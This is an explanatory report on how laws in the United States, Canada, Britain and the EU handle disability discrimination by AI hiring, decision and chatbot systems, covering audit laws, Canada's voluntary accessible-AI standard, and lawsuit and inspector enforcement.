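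Adding a row for disability would not have solved the problem, because employers lack the data and an average over all disabled applicants can look fine even if the software disadvantages some of them. The city could have required a different test, such as matched recordings, or at least a statement that the auditor had not looked at disability. Without either, an employer can describe its software as independently audited for bias, and an applicant with a stutter may reasonably believe that the audit covered people like them.

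The law helps disabled applicants in one way, by requiring employers to give notice at least ten business days before they use the software. The notice must explain how to ask for an accommodation or a different selection process. But the city's rules do not require employers to offer a different process. An applicant who needs one because of a disability still depends on the ADA or on the city's and state's general discrimination laws.

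Few employers seem to have followed the law in its first months. For the 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since an employer can decide that its software doesn't "substantially assist" its decisions and so needs no audit. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that ignores the law.

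### Illinois and California changed existing laws

Illinois has regulated AI in hiring since January 2020, when its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act took effect. Employers must tell applicants that software will analyze their recorded interviews, explain in general terms how it works, and get their consent. The law doesn't mention disability. An autistic applicant who learns that the software evaluates facial expressions can object beforehand, but may lose the chance at the job by refusing.

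A second Illinois law, passed in August 2024, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, which already banned disability discrimination at work. Since January 1, 2026, the act has also banned employers from using AI in employment decisions in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and has required them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI for those decisions. If federal agencies kept avoiding cases about discriminatory effects, a rejected applicant in Chicago could still take a complaint to the state's human rights department.

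California's rules address disability in the most detail. The state's Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under California's employment discrimination law, finished them in June 2025, and they took effect on October 1. They cover employers' use of games, puzzles, résumé screening and software that analyzes a person's voice or face. The council said a system that measures reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and that an employer may need to provide an accommodation. A game that is likely to reveal a disability can count as a medical examination.

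This is close to the guidance that the EEOC published in 2022 and removed in 2025, but California's version is a regulation, which a new administration can't withdraw just by removing it from a website. The rules also require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, which would help someone like Mobley, whose case depends on records of how software treated him years earlier. Employers do not have to test their software, but a court may consider whether they did, and how well, when it decides a discrimination claim.

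### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The provision exempted general laws that treat AI like any comparable tool. It would probably have suspended Colorado's AI law and New York City's audit requirement, while a state's ordinary ban on disability discrimination would have stayed in force. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

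President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. He singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it could force AI models to give false results.

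An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A court would have to strike the law down or Congress would have to override it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do so, but no general override appears to have become law by early December 2026. The possibility of an override may still matter to a legislator deciding whether to spend a year on a bill that the federal government might invalidate.

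Other members of Congress want federal law to do more. The AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in September 2024 and again in December 2025, would ban AI that discriminates in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. It names disability, requires independent testing before and after a system goes into use, and lets individuals sue. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in 2019, would require companies to assess the effects of their automated decisions and report to the FTC. Neither had become law by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

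Members of Congress proposed the Algorithmic Accountability Act before most of the hiring tools now being challenged in court were widely used. Congress has not passed it in about seven years, a delay that is hard to blame on the speed of AI.

### Did early laws do better than late ones?

| Law | Does it name disability? | Who owes what | Start | Postponed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview law (2019) | No | Employers tell applicants about the AI and get consent | January 2020 | No |
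| New York City Local Law 144 (2021) | No | Employers publish yearly audits and give notice | July 2023 | Yes, by six months |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Yes | Developers and deployers take reasonable care; deployers assess systems and explain rejections | Never | Yes, then replaced |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | Providers make high-risk systems accessible and check for bias; some deployers assess effects on rights | February 2025 to August 2028 | Yes, by 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems |
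| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment (2024) | Yes, through the act it amends | Employers avoid discriminatory effects and disclose AI use | January 2026 | No |
| California employment rules (2025) | Yes, with examples | Employers avoid discrimination, accommodate and keep records | October 2025 | No |

The two earliest laws omit disability. Legislators' failure to understand the problem is an unlikely explanation in New York City, since screen-outs had been illegal for 31 years when it passed its law. The city modeled its audit on comparisons by race and sex that employers already knew how to make, and disability doesn't fit them. Dickinson's warning that early rules lock in bad guesses about technology applies a little better to the EU, where lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. But that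 chapter began to apply on time in August 2025. The delayed duties cover uses such as hiring and credit, which the Commission had foreseen from the beginning.

The kind of law explains the results better than timing does. The Illinois amendment and the California rules were both attached to discrimination statutes that already had an agency and a complaints process. They required no technical standards or new authorities, and employers had little basis for arguing that they needed more time to stop discriminating. The EU and Colorado built new systems of assessments and documentation, which gave companies more to object to and lawmakers more to postpone. Six laws are too few to prove a pattern, but the American web accessibility rule fits it, since the general duty stayed in force while the detailed requirements were delayed.

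Legislatures should do more than amend old statutes. In Illinois and California, a disabled applicant still has to suspect discrimination, complain and find evidence. The EU and Colorado laws would have made companies check for discrimination before anyone complained. New York City's law is in force and does make employers check, but the audits do not cover disability.

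## Canada's voluntary standard for accessible AI

In December 2025, Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body with about 60 staff that writes standards under the Accessible Canada Act, published *CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* (2025). The standard's requirements for AI deal with disability in more detail than any AI law in Europe or the United States, but they are voluntary. The agency claimed to be first in a news release, *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, timed for the International Day of Persons with Disabilities.

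### Sixteen months from guide to standard

Accessibility Standards Canada first published informal advice, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in August 2024 for organizations to use while a committee worked on the standard. The Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto prepared the draft, and its director, Jutta Treviranus, chaired the committee. The 17 members included people from Adobe, Statistics Canada, Canada's telecommunications regulator and several universities. Another member was Kave Noori of the European Disability Forum, which later opposed the EU's AI omnibus.

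Accessibility Standards Canada's *Standards work program* shows that the draft standard had cleared the committee stage by November 2024. The public had 60 days to comment, until May 5, 2025, and the agency published the final text on December 3, slightly ahead of its target of early 2026. The American web accessibility rule took almost 14 years from first notice to final version, but Accessibility Standards Canada had an easier job because a voluntary standard needs no cost estimate and gives nobody a reason to sue.

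The final standard is weaker than the 2024 guide in some places and stronger in others. The guide set a 24-hour limit for responding to feedback, while the standard only requires a "timely" response. The guide advised against any use of AI to monitor disabled employees and clients, while the standard forbids only monitoring that is discriminatory or aimed specifically at them. But the guide's clause on individual choice covered only AI that decides without supervision, while the standard's clause also covers AI that helps a person decide.

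### What an organization has to do

The most conventional part of the standard requires AI systems to meet the relevant accessibility requirements in EN 301 549. These apply to the chat window a customer sees and to the tools that developers and auditors use, so a blind data scientist should be able to operate the software that trains the model. They also apply to what the AI produces, so if a department has a coding model build a form, the form must meet the same requirements as one that a programmer wrote.

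Under the standard, AI that makes or influences decisions must work about as accurately and reliably for disabled people as for everyone else, and organizations must report its results for disabled people separately. They must also look for small harms that add up, such as when a dozen automated systems each make the same person wait a little longer. They may not use AI to analyze disabled people's emotions, which would rule out interview software that reads disabled candidates' feelings from their faces. Employers rarely know who is disabled, so the safe course would be to stop using such software on anyone.

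The standard distinguishes biased data from what it calls statistical discrimination. Suppose 50 of 100,000 past claimants had a rare muscle disease. Even if the training data represented them perfectly, a model that got all 50 wrong could still be right 99.95 percent of the time. A developer who tunes the model for overall accuracy has almost no reason to fix those errors. The standard therefore relies on a way to opt out of the AI decision, as well as on better data, to protect people whose circumstances are unusual.

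The standard requires organizations to tell people when AI is involved in a decision about them and to let them ask for an alternative. People can choose a decision made without AI or one in which a human oversees the AI and verifies the result. The alternative must be as available, timely, cheap and convenient as the AI. People must also be able to contest a decision and appeal against the proposed remedy. For example, if a camera supervises an exam by tracking eye movements, a blind student must be able to ask for a human supervisor without penalty.

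The standard says disabled people must be able to take part at every stage, from choosing data to monitoring the finished system, and organizations must pay those who test it. In *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), the Canadian Association of the Deaf (CAD-ASC) complained that the draft mentioned pay only at the testing stage, when changes are already expensive. The final text calls for "compensated" involvement in design generally, but it specifies payment only for testing and for assessing a system's impact before use.

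### Why it sets processes

The standard's introduction acknowledges that precise, testable specifications are the best way to support compliance. But it says precision would not address the variety in disabled people's needs and uses of AI, "nor would it keep pace with the changes in the field of AI". The standard therefore specifies processes and intended outcomes, with more precise guidance to follow.

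The first reason is the stronger one, and it doesn't depend on how fast AI changes. No single pass mark for speech software suits a person who stutters, a person recovering from a stroke and a deaf person who speaks. The argument about speed is more doubtful for interfaces, because there the standard relies on EN 301 549 and names the 2024 Canadian edition, which is identical to the European edition from 2021. Two days after the standard came out, the government registered digital accessibility rules that follow each new edition of EN 301 549. The standard's interface requirements could therefore go out of date before the rest of it, although Accessibility Standards Canada must start a review within four years.

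W3C's approach is closer to a checklist. Besides WCAG, it published the Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines in 2015, which cover software for creating web content. Disabled authors must be able to use the software, and it must help all authors produce accessible pages, much as the Canadian clauses cover both AI tools and their outputs. Neither these guidelines nor WCAG covers whether a decision about a person was fair.

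International human rights texts are broader and much less specific. The UN disability convention does not mention AI. In a 2022 report, Gerard Quinn, then the UN's special rapporteur on disability rights, urged governments and companies to consult disabled people about AI and guard against discrimination. Accessibility Standards Canada lists 14 articles of the convention that its standard aligns with. Oddly, the list leaves out Article 12, which covers disabled people's right to make their own legal decisions with support, even though the standard depends heavily on informed consent.

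The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in 2024, and Canada has signed it. It requires governments to take due account of the needs and vulnerabilities of disabled people and children. It lacks the Canadian standard's detailed instructions, but it legally binds countries that ratify it, whereas the Canadian standard is voluntary.

### A benefits office buys an eligibility tool

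Suppose a federal office that pays a disability benefit wants software that reads applications and recommends whether to approve them. If the office followed the standard, it would do roughly the following:

1. Write a plan that shows where people control the tool and how applicants can avoid it. Announce the plan publicly and notify national disability organizations.
2. Check with disabled people whether the training data suit the task. If the vendor used ten years of the office's own decisions, and officers used to refuse people with long gaps between medical appointments, the model may have learned to do the same. That would hurt applicants with multiple sclerosis, who can go months without symptoms.
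3. Put accessibility and fairness requirements into the tender. Pay disabled people to test the tool and assess its impact, and have neutral experts verify it before signing.
4. Include a right to end the contract if the tool stops meeting those requirements.
5. Train staff, and keep enough experienced officers to decide cases without the tool.
6. Tell applicants in plain language what the tool does, what its recommendations depend on and who is responsible for them. Let them choose a human decision.
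7. Monitor the results, record harms and contested decisions in a public registry, and stop using the tool if it no longer treats disabled people fairly.

The right to a human decision would probably cost the most. If the tool answers in two days but an applicant who asks for an officer waits four months, the applicant has not received an equivalent alternative. An office that gets 50,000 applications a year would need about six full-time officers if a tenth of applicants asked for one and each case took two hours. If half asked, it would need about thirty, and much of the saving from the software might disappear.

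An applicant the office refused could learn the basis for the recommendation and contest it. In the Workday case, by contrast, more than three years after Derek Mobley sued, he and his fellow plaintiffs are still arguing over what the software did.

Some of this is already binding on federal departments, which must follow the government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, including its impact assessment. From December 2028, under the regulation in the Canada Gazette, a department must also obtain an accessibility assessment when it buys web software. That assessment would cover the application form but not the fairness of the recommendation.

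### Could the office comply and still be unfair?

The office could follow all seven steps and still end up with a bad tool. It might consult three disability organizations that have no members with multiple sclerosis. The testers might find the form easy to use, and the experts might never try an application with gaps in the medical record.

The standard also requires a result, since the tool must perform "comparably" for disabled people, but it doesn't say how large a difference is acceptable. If the tool wrongly refuses 2 percent of applicants in general and 3 percent of those with a particular condition, the vendor can describe that as a difference of one percentage point, and the applicants can describe it as a 50 percent higher risk. Organizations are supposed to set limits with disability groups, so two offices could use the same tool under different limits.

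CAD-ASC asked for separate results for each type of disability and for people with more than one, such as deafblind people. The final text still requires separate results only for "people with disabilities" as a group. A company could meet this requirement with a single average, like the one that hid the rejection of every speech-impaired applicant in the earlier hiring example.

The association also objected to the promise that disabled people will not lose rights because of AI. Canadian employers can already refuse an accommodation that would cause undue hardship. If a small firm lawfully rejects a deaf applicant because interpreters cost too much, and an AI system then rejects the next deaf applicant for the same reason, the second applicant has not lost a right because of AI. The association wanted the text to say that people should gain their full rights, but the wording about losing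 rights stayed.

Some of the firmest protections are also not requirements. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Summary of Standard CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* (2025) states that deaf users "must be able to choose a human interpreter". The full standard puts the equivalent sentence in a note, and its definitions state that notes contain no requirements. The clause requires only that organizations evaluate possible inequities together with the person who would use the AI. A hospital could do this evaluation with a deaf patient and still offer an avatar instead of a human interpreter.

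Accessibility Standards Canada intends the standard to be usable for conformity assessment, in which an assessor checks whether an organization meets it. Some clauses suit this better than others:

| Requirement | What an assessor could check | What would be left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral experts verify the system before purchase | The date and authorship of their report | Whether they looked for the right problems |
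| People can ask for a human decision | Whether the option exists and how long it takes | Whether applicants feel safe using it |
| The system performs comparably for disabled people | Error rates, if the office knows who is disabled | How large a difference is acceptable |
| Disabled people take part in decisions | Minutes of meetings and records of payment | Whether anyone acted on their advice |
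| The organization keeps a public registry of harms | Whether the registry exists and is accessible | Whether it is complete |

The registry is particularly weak because each organization keeps its own. CAD-ASC warned that this could amount to self-regulation by more than 7,000 federally regulated bodies, and proposed a registry run by disabled people instead. The final text anticipates a shared monitoring system but does not require anyone to create one.

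Volume is also a problem, because organizations must announce every planned AI system to national disability organizations, even one that does not affect disabled people. If those 7,000 bodies each adopted two systems a year, the disability organizations would receive more than 50 notices every working day. Accessibility Standards Canada lists "consultation fatigue" among its main risks in its *Departmental Plan* for 2026–27.

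Even so, a process standard can help disabled people prove discrimination, which has been their greatest difficulty in court. A ban on discrimination does not by itself require an office to record which data it used or how often officers overruled the tool. An office that followed the Canadian standard would have a plan, an expert report, separate results for disabled people and a list of complaints. If it discriminated anyway, an applicant with access to those documents would have a much better chance of proving it.

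### Making it binding

The standard has no legal force of its own, and organizations may use it "in whole or in part". The benefits office could adopt the staff training, leave out the right to a human decision and still tell the public that it uses the standard. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to the office's decisions.

Writing the standard into a contract is the quickest way to make it binding on someone. Canadian HR Reporter's *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?* (2026), an opinion column by Lorin MacDonald, recommends the standard to employers as a benchmark for buying hiring software. MacDonald points out that Ontario has required larger employers since January 2026 to disclose in job advertisements that they use AI in selection, but that an employer can meet this requirement while using software a blind applicant cannot use. If an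 employer wrote the standard into its contract, the vendor would owe the employer the testing and the expert check. A rejected applicant usually could not enforce that contract, though, and would have to rely on the employer to do so.

The government could also put the standard into a regulation under the Accessible Canada Act, which would make it mandatory, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Guidance overview of regulatory amendments*. It has already done this with the Canadian edition of EN 301 549. Accessibility Standards Canada adopted that edition in May 2024, and the government proposed a regulation that December and finalized it a year later. The first duties start in December 2027, about three years and seven months after adoption. At the same pace, the first duties under the AI standard would start around July 2029.

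The government is already behind that schedule. Its earlier proposal took seven months, but a year after the AI standard came out, there appears to be no proposal to make it binding. The department has said only that the next phase of its digital rules "could include" AI. Because the standard is already written, most of the remaining wait would be for consultation, cost estimates and notice to the organizations that have to comply, rather than for changes in AI.

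Copying the whole standard into law would be difficult. For its first digital rules, the government estimated costs of about $310 million and benefits of $1,210 million over ten years, in Canadian dollars. Much of the benefit is time people save by not having to phone or visit an office. Fairer decisions on benefit claims would be much harder to value in dollars. A regulator would also find it hard to fine a bank for failing to involve disabled people "meaningfully". It could more easily start with the clauses an assessor can check, such as the notice, the expert report and the right to a human decision.

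In 2026, supporters of the standard mostly encouraged people to use it. Accessibility Standards Canada planned to promote voluntary use by federal departments and to measure its success partly by how often accessibility plans refer to its standards and guides. A department can refer to them without changing any of its software. *Canadian Human Rights Commission urges government to engage diverse communities* (So, 2026) reports that the commission wanted the government to advance accessibility as it rolled out AI for All, the national AI strategy. The federal Accessibility Commissioner also discussed AI with industry groups.

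As of early December 2026, no federal department or company appears to have announced that it had formally adopted the standard. Accessibility Standards Canada is working on another standard, for AI authoring tools, which will also be voluntary unless the government puts it into a regulation.

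## Who enforces accessibility law, and how fast

Canada's AI standard is voluntary, so nobody enforces it, but binding rules can go unenforced too. One reply to the argument that law cannot keep pace with AI is that the law already covers most AI barriers, and the real delay is in enforcing it. Testing that reply is easier if we know who has to act after a company breaks a rule, what it costs them and how long it takes. In the United States, the person who has to act is usually a disabled person with a lawyer. In Britain it is a disabled person who may not be able to afford a lawyer, and in the European Union it should be a public inspector.

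### Lawsuits in the United States

A customer who sues a business under Title III of the ADA can win a court order and legal fees but no damages, as the disability rights lawyer William Goren explains in Illinois Lawyer Now's *Enacted Georgia Legislation with Implications Everywhere* (2026). Because a losing business pays the customer's lawyer, a lawyer may take the case without charging the customer. Private suits matter more now that federal agencies have stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases and postponed the web accessibility rule for governments. The National Federation of the Blind is challenging that delay in court.

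Launey and Vu (2026), of the law firm Seyfarth, counted 3,117 federal lawsuits over inaccessible websites in 2025, 27 percent more than in 2024 and close to the record of 3,255 in 2022. They searched court records by keyword, so they may have missed some. Level Access, a company that sells accessibility services, added the state court cases it tracks and got a total of more than 5,000. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted 5,006 federal suits under all of Title III in the first half of 2026, 9 percent more than a year earlier, but that count includes disputes about ramps and parking spaces.

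New York's federal courts received 1,021 of the 2025 website suits, Florida's 961 and California's four. Launey and Vu explain that California's count is low because appeals courts there have held that the ADA does not cover online-only businesses, while most federal trial judges in New York who have considered the question think it does.

Judges also disagree about who may sue. A plaintiff must show a real prospect of future harm, which in a website case usually means intending to return to the site. Nakata describes two opposite rulings from August 2026. In New York, a blind man named Fernandez sued the leather-goods company Buffalo Billfold over a website he said did not work with his screen reader. The court rejected the case shortly before trial because he had been looking for Brazilian leather, which the company had never sold, and it concluded that he was a "tester" who did not intend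 to return. In Florida, a blind tester sued a clothing store and won. The court found it enough that he said he planned to visit "in the near future", but the store never defended itself, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

Nakata asks how a blind customer is supposed to find out what a company sells without searching its website. New York plaintiffs have responded to stricter federal rulings by filing in state courts.

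### State laws against serial claims

A lawyer who earns a fee from each case has a reason to file many similar ones. Vu (2026), in *Missouri Passes Law to Deter Abusive Website Litigation*, found that one plaintiff, represented by one law firm, brought all 121 website suits filed in Missouri in 2024 and 2025. Missouri, Utah and Georgia passed laws in 2026 that let a business sue back.

| | Missouri | Utah | Georgia |
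|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 28, 2026 | May 6, 2026 | July 1, 2026 |
| What the business must show | The suit's main purpose was to extract a payment | The suit's main purpose was to extract a payment | Only that the suit failed |
| What creates a presumption of abuse | Fixing the fault within 90 days of notice | Trying in good faith to fix it within 30 days, or fixing it within 90 | No presumption needed |
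| What the court can award | Legal fees, plus up to three times that amount | Legal fees, plus up to three times that amount | Actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees; triple damages if the plaintiff ignored a warning |
| When the law ends | For companies and public bodies, when the Justice Department issues web standards under Title III | July 1, 2031 | No end date |

Business groups argue that many of these suits do little for disabled customers. The Missouri Chamber's *Governor signs tort reform bill into law* (2026) says they often concern technicalities rather than meaningful improvements, and NFIB, a small-business lobby, argued similarly in Georgia. A small shop may well find it cheaper to settle than to win, and Title III has no official standard it can check its site against. Notice can help the customer too, because a shop that fixes its checkout page within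 90 days of an email gives the customer what a contested lawsuit might have taken a year or more to deliver.

The American Council of the Blind opposes a federal bill that would give businesses 30 days to remove barriers in buildings. Its *Speak Out Against a New "Notice and Cure" Bill* (2026) argues that businesses have had 36 years to learn what the ADA requires, and that customers should not have to give notice and then wait. The same objection applies to websites, because a business that can avoid any cost by fixing a fault after the first complaint has little reason to look for faults earlier. Lawyers usually earn nothing from a successful notice. The United States has no inspector of shops' websites, and serial plaintiffs come closest to filling that role.

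Under the Utah Legislature's *Disability Litigation Amendments* (2026), a business that tried to fix its site and failed can still benefit from the presumption. The Missouri General Assembly's *Act Against Abusive Website or Web Content Access Litigation* (2026) also protects public bodies, so a blind resident who sues a county over its benefits website could face a suit in return. Counties already have a technical standard under Title II, but only a Title III standard would end the Missouri law.

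The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1470* (2026) is the harshest law because it contains no test of whether a suit was abusive. If a blind customer sued a Georgia company and lost because they wanted the wrong kind of leather, the customer and their lawyer would owe at least $10,000 plus the company's legal fees. Goren expects courts to strike the law down because a state cannot obstruct a federal right, but thinks no lawyer will take a website case in Georgia until then.

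It is too early to know how much these laws will deter suits. Vu could not find any lawsuits under a similar law that Kansas passed in 2023, but Kansas had few website cases to begin with. Congress is also considering a bill that would give businesses 180 days to fix their websites, which an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner supports. The Websites and Software Applications Accessibility Act would instead give agencies a year to propose digital accessibility rules and another year to finish them, according to Braille Monitor (2025). A standard would address the businesses' best argument without making each customer wait for a repair.

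### Individual claims in Britain

Lawson (2025), in *Accessibility and the Limits of the Equality Act 2010*, writes that Britain's framework "remains substantially the same" as the one Parliament created in the Disability Discrimination Act 1995. The duty to make adjustments covers chatbots as well as staircases, so the framework's age alone is not a defect. Lawson's stronger criticism is that the duty depends on individuals to enforce it.

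A service provider must anticipate disabled customers' needs, but a customer can sue only after suffering a substantial disadvantage, so nobody can use the duty to stop a bank from launching an inaccessible chatbot. Claims about services go to the county court, or the sheriff court in Scotland, and can cost tens of thousands of pounds. A customer who loses may also have to pay the other side's costs, whereas personal injury claimants have some protection from this. The government has been reviewing the problem since 2019.

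The word "reasonable" adds to the risk because neither side can be sure what a judge will require. Ministers could reduce the uncertainty with regulations that list steps organizations must always treat as reasonable, such as labeling buttons. They have never used that power, which is partly why enforcement is slower here.

The duty to make adjustments had always covered public sector websites, but Lawson thinks it achieved little until regulations in 2018 added technical requirements and regular government checks. Even so, the government acknowledged in guidance last updated in September 2024 that most public sector websites and apps still fell short, according to Hogan Lovells' *From Alignment to Autonomy*.

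The regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has no special powers over AI, but its general powers apply whatever technology is used. It can fund test cases and investigate organizations that it suspects of unlawful discrimination. Public bodies must also consider equality when they make decisions, and the commission can issue a compliance notice or go to court if they do not. If a council bought software to rank housing applications without considering disabled applicants, the commission could make it reconsider. The council could then lawfully choose the same software, because this duty covers only the decision-making process.

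The commission's budget has also shrunk, from £70.3 million in 2007 to £17.1 million in 2022–23, a cut of about three quarters before adjusting for inflation. Lawson wants a separate accessibility act with a stronger system of regulation, drawing on the Canadian and European laws.

### Inspectors in the European Union

The European Accessibility Act makes national authorities responsible for checking products and services and following up complaints. They can order a company to correct a fault and, if it refuses, take a product off the market. Customers can also go to court or to an administrative body, and a disability organization can act for them with their consent.

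Lawmakers adopted the directive in 2019 and gave countries six years to prepare, but Germany's inspectors were still late. Its 16 states decided to share one authority, the MLBF in Magdeburg, which took full responsibility on September 26, 2025, according to *Barrierefreiheitsstärkungsgesetz (BFSG)*, a page by Bavaria's trade inspectorate (Gewerbeaufsicht Bayern). That was 90 days after companies had to comply. In June 2026, the responsible state ministry (Ministerium für Arbeit, Soziales, Gesundheit und Gleichstellung Sachsen-Anhalt) issued a press release, *Zugang zu modernen Produkten und Dienstleistungen für Alle* (2026), whose headline still described the authority as taking shape.

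The sums involved were small. A state that set up its own office would have needed at least three or four full-time staff, including an IT expert, according to the Mecklenburg-Vorpommern state parliament's *Gesetz zum Staatsvertrag zur Aufgabenerfüllung nach dem Barrierefreiheitsstärkungsgesetz*. The states pooled the work to save money and to treat companies the same way across the country. This delay had administrative causes unrelated to the speed of technology.

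Sweden's telecommunications regulator, PTS, tested 15 websites before the law took effect and found 14 of them very difficult for some disabled people to use (PTS, 2024). *Så tillgängliga är svenska webbplatser* (PTS, 2026) reports that the agency has since used supervision, guidance, automated monitoring and a new user council. The minutes of a council meeting, *Minnesanteckningar användarråd 12 juni 2026* (PTS, 2026), put the lowest penalty at 10,000 kronor, or roughly €900.

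A less official source, *Reach more people* (Kaulfersch, 2026), a blog post for the accessibility software company Eye-Able, attributes to PTS a figure of 28 investigations into online shops. That is about three per million Swedes, compared with nine federal website suits per million Americans in 2025. But PTS was reviewing major retailers, so each case could help more customers than a suit against a small shop.

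Some evidence suggests that inspection works. Digg, the Swedish agency that monitors public sector websites, reports in *Övervakning av digital offentlig service i Sverige 2022-2024* that sites it checked again a year or more later had improved significantly. Digg thinks its monitoring contributed, though some of those sites might have improved anyway. Digg's more thorough checks found few websites and no apps with good accessibility.

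In 2026 AbilityNet's *Global regulation trends* still saw no widespread enforcement of the European Accessibility Act. It expected more as the authorities became established.

### A blind customer and a bank's chatbot

Suppose a blind woman who opened her bank account in 2026 loses her card. The bank has branches, but it has closed its card hotline and directs customers to a website chatbot that it bought from another company. Her screen reader announces the send button only as "button" and does not read out the chatbot's replies.

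| | New York | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | ADA, Title III | Equality Act 2010 | German law that implements the European Accessibility Act |
| Who has to act | The customer and her lawyer | The customer, with a lawyer if she can afford one | The inspectorate, once she complains |
| Technical standard | None, though a judge can order the bank to meet WCAG | None for private companies | EN 301 549 |
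| Cost to her | Possibly nothing, if a lawyer takes the case for the fees | Possibly tens of thousands of pounds in court | None for a complaint |
| What she can get | A working chatbot | A working chatbot and damages | A working chatbot |
| Likely time | Months if the bank settles, years if it fights | Months if the bank settles, years if it fights | Unclear, as the inspectorate has little record so far |

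Small changes to the facts could change the outcome. If the bank were online-only, she would probably still have a claim in New York but not in California. If she lived in Missouri and wrote to the bank, and it repaired the chatbot within 90 days, a court would presume that any later suit over the fault was abusive. In Germany, the bank might argue that an account opened before June 28, 2025 is exempt for now, because the Act generally applies to contracts made since then.

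In England, a disabled bank customer would probably do better to take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service than to court. The service is free, and normally takes a case after the bank has had eight weeks to respond. British banks must also follow the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which requires good outcomes for all customers, including disabled ones. AbilityNet calls the duty a significant driver of accessibility in financial services, though the authority doesn't settle individual disputes.

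The reply to the pacing argument is mostly right about this chatbot, because the law in New York, England and Germany covered the fault before the bank bought the software. But the law in New York and England lacks standards, which slows enforcement. A customer there has to persuade a judge that the bank denied her fair access, whereas a German inspector can test the send button against a list of requirements.

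### What AI changes

A lawsuit or complaint starts only when someone notices a problem. Suppose a chatbot works with a blind customer's screen reader but wrongly tells her that a replacement card is free. A sighted customer might see the fee in a table on the same page. If the table isn't properly labeled, the blind customer might miss it and not know to complain until the charge appears on her statement.

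An inspector can look for faults without waiting for a complaint, but PTS says its automated checks miss problems with comprehensibility, information structure and clear language. An inspector would have to question the chatbot and check its replies to find the wrong answer about the fee. Those replies might change whenever the vendor updated the model, so the speed of AI does make enforcement harder here. Missouri's law creates a similar difficulty for customers, whose notice must describe the fault in enough detail for the business to find and correct it. That is much harder to do for an answer the chatbot gave once than for an unlabeled button.

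The bank is responsible for its service, but it may depend on the vendor to change the chatbot's code, and its 90 days could pass before a fix is ready. A suit against one bank also doesn't directly help customers of other banks that use the same software. The Workday case may make some vendors directly liable, but it concerns hiring.

Buyers can press vendors on accessibility before anyone complains. Virginia now requires companies selling it technology to provide an accessibility report by a qualified expert before the state uses the product, and a plan to fix any faults, according to QualityLogic's *Accessibility Industry Update* (2026). A bank could demand the same in its contract.

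AI also makes the law easier to enforce. Regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can use software to scan thousands of websites for missing labels, and customers can use a chatbot to help write a complaint. Vu (2025) found that people without lawyers filed 1,867 federal Title III suits in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 1,774 in all of 2024. The monthly rate rose 40 percent, from about 148 to 207.

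Vu attributes much of the increase to tools such as ChatGPT. Some of the evidence is circumstantial, such as citations of cases that don't exist and long briefs that appear faster than anyone could type them. Vu defends businesses and mostly sees the costs, which are real. In Seyfarth Shaw's *Minh Vu Discusses the Rise of AI‑Driven Pro Se Litigation* (2026), Vu describes opponents who answered court filings within an hour. But some of these plaintiffs probably had good claims and could not find a lawyer. In Georgia, where Goren expects lawyers to turn away website cases, a blind customer might now draft a complaint with a chatbot's help. If the complaint cited an invented case and the judge threw it out, the customer could owe the business $10,000 and its legal fees.
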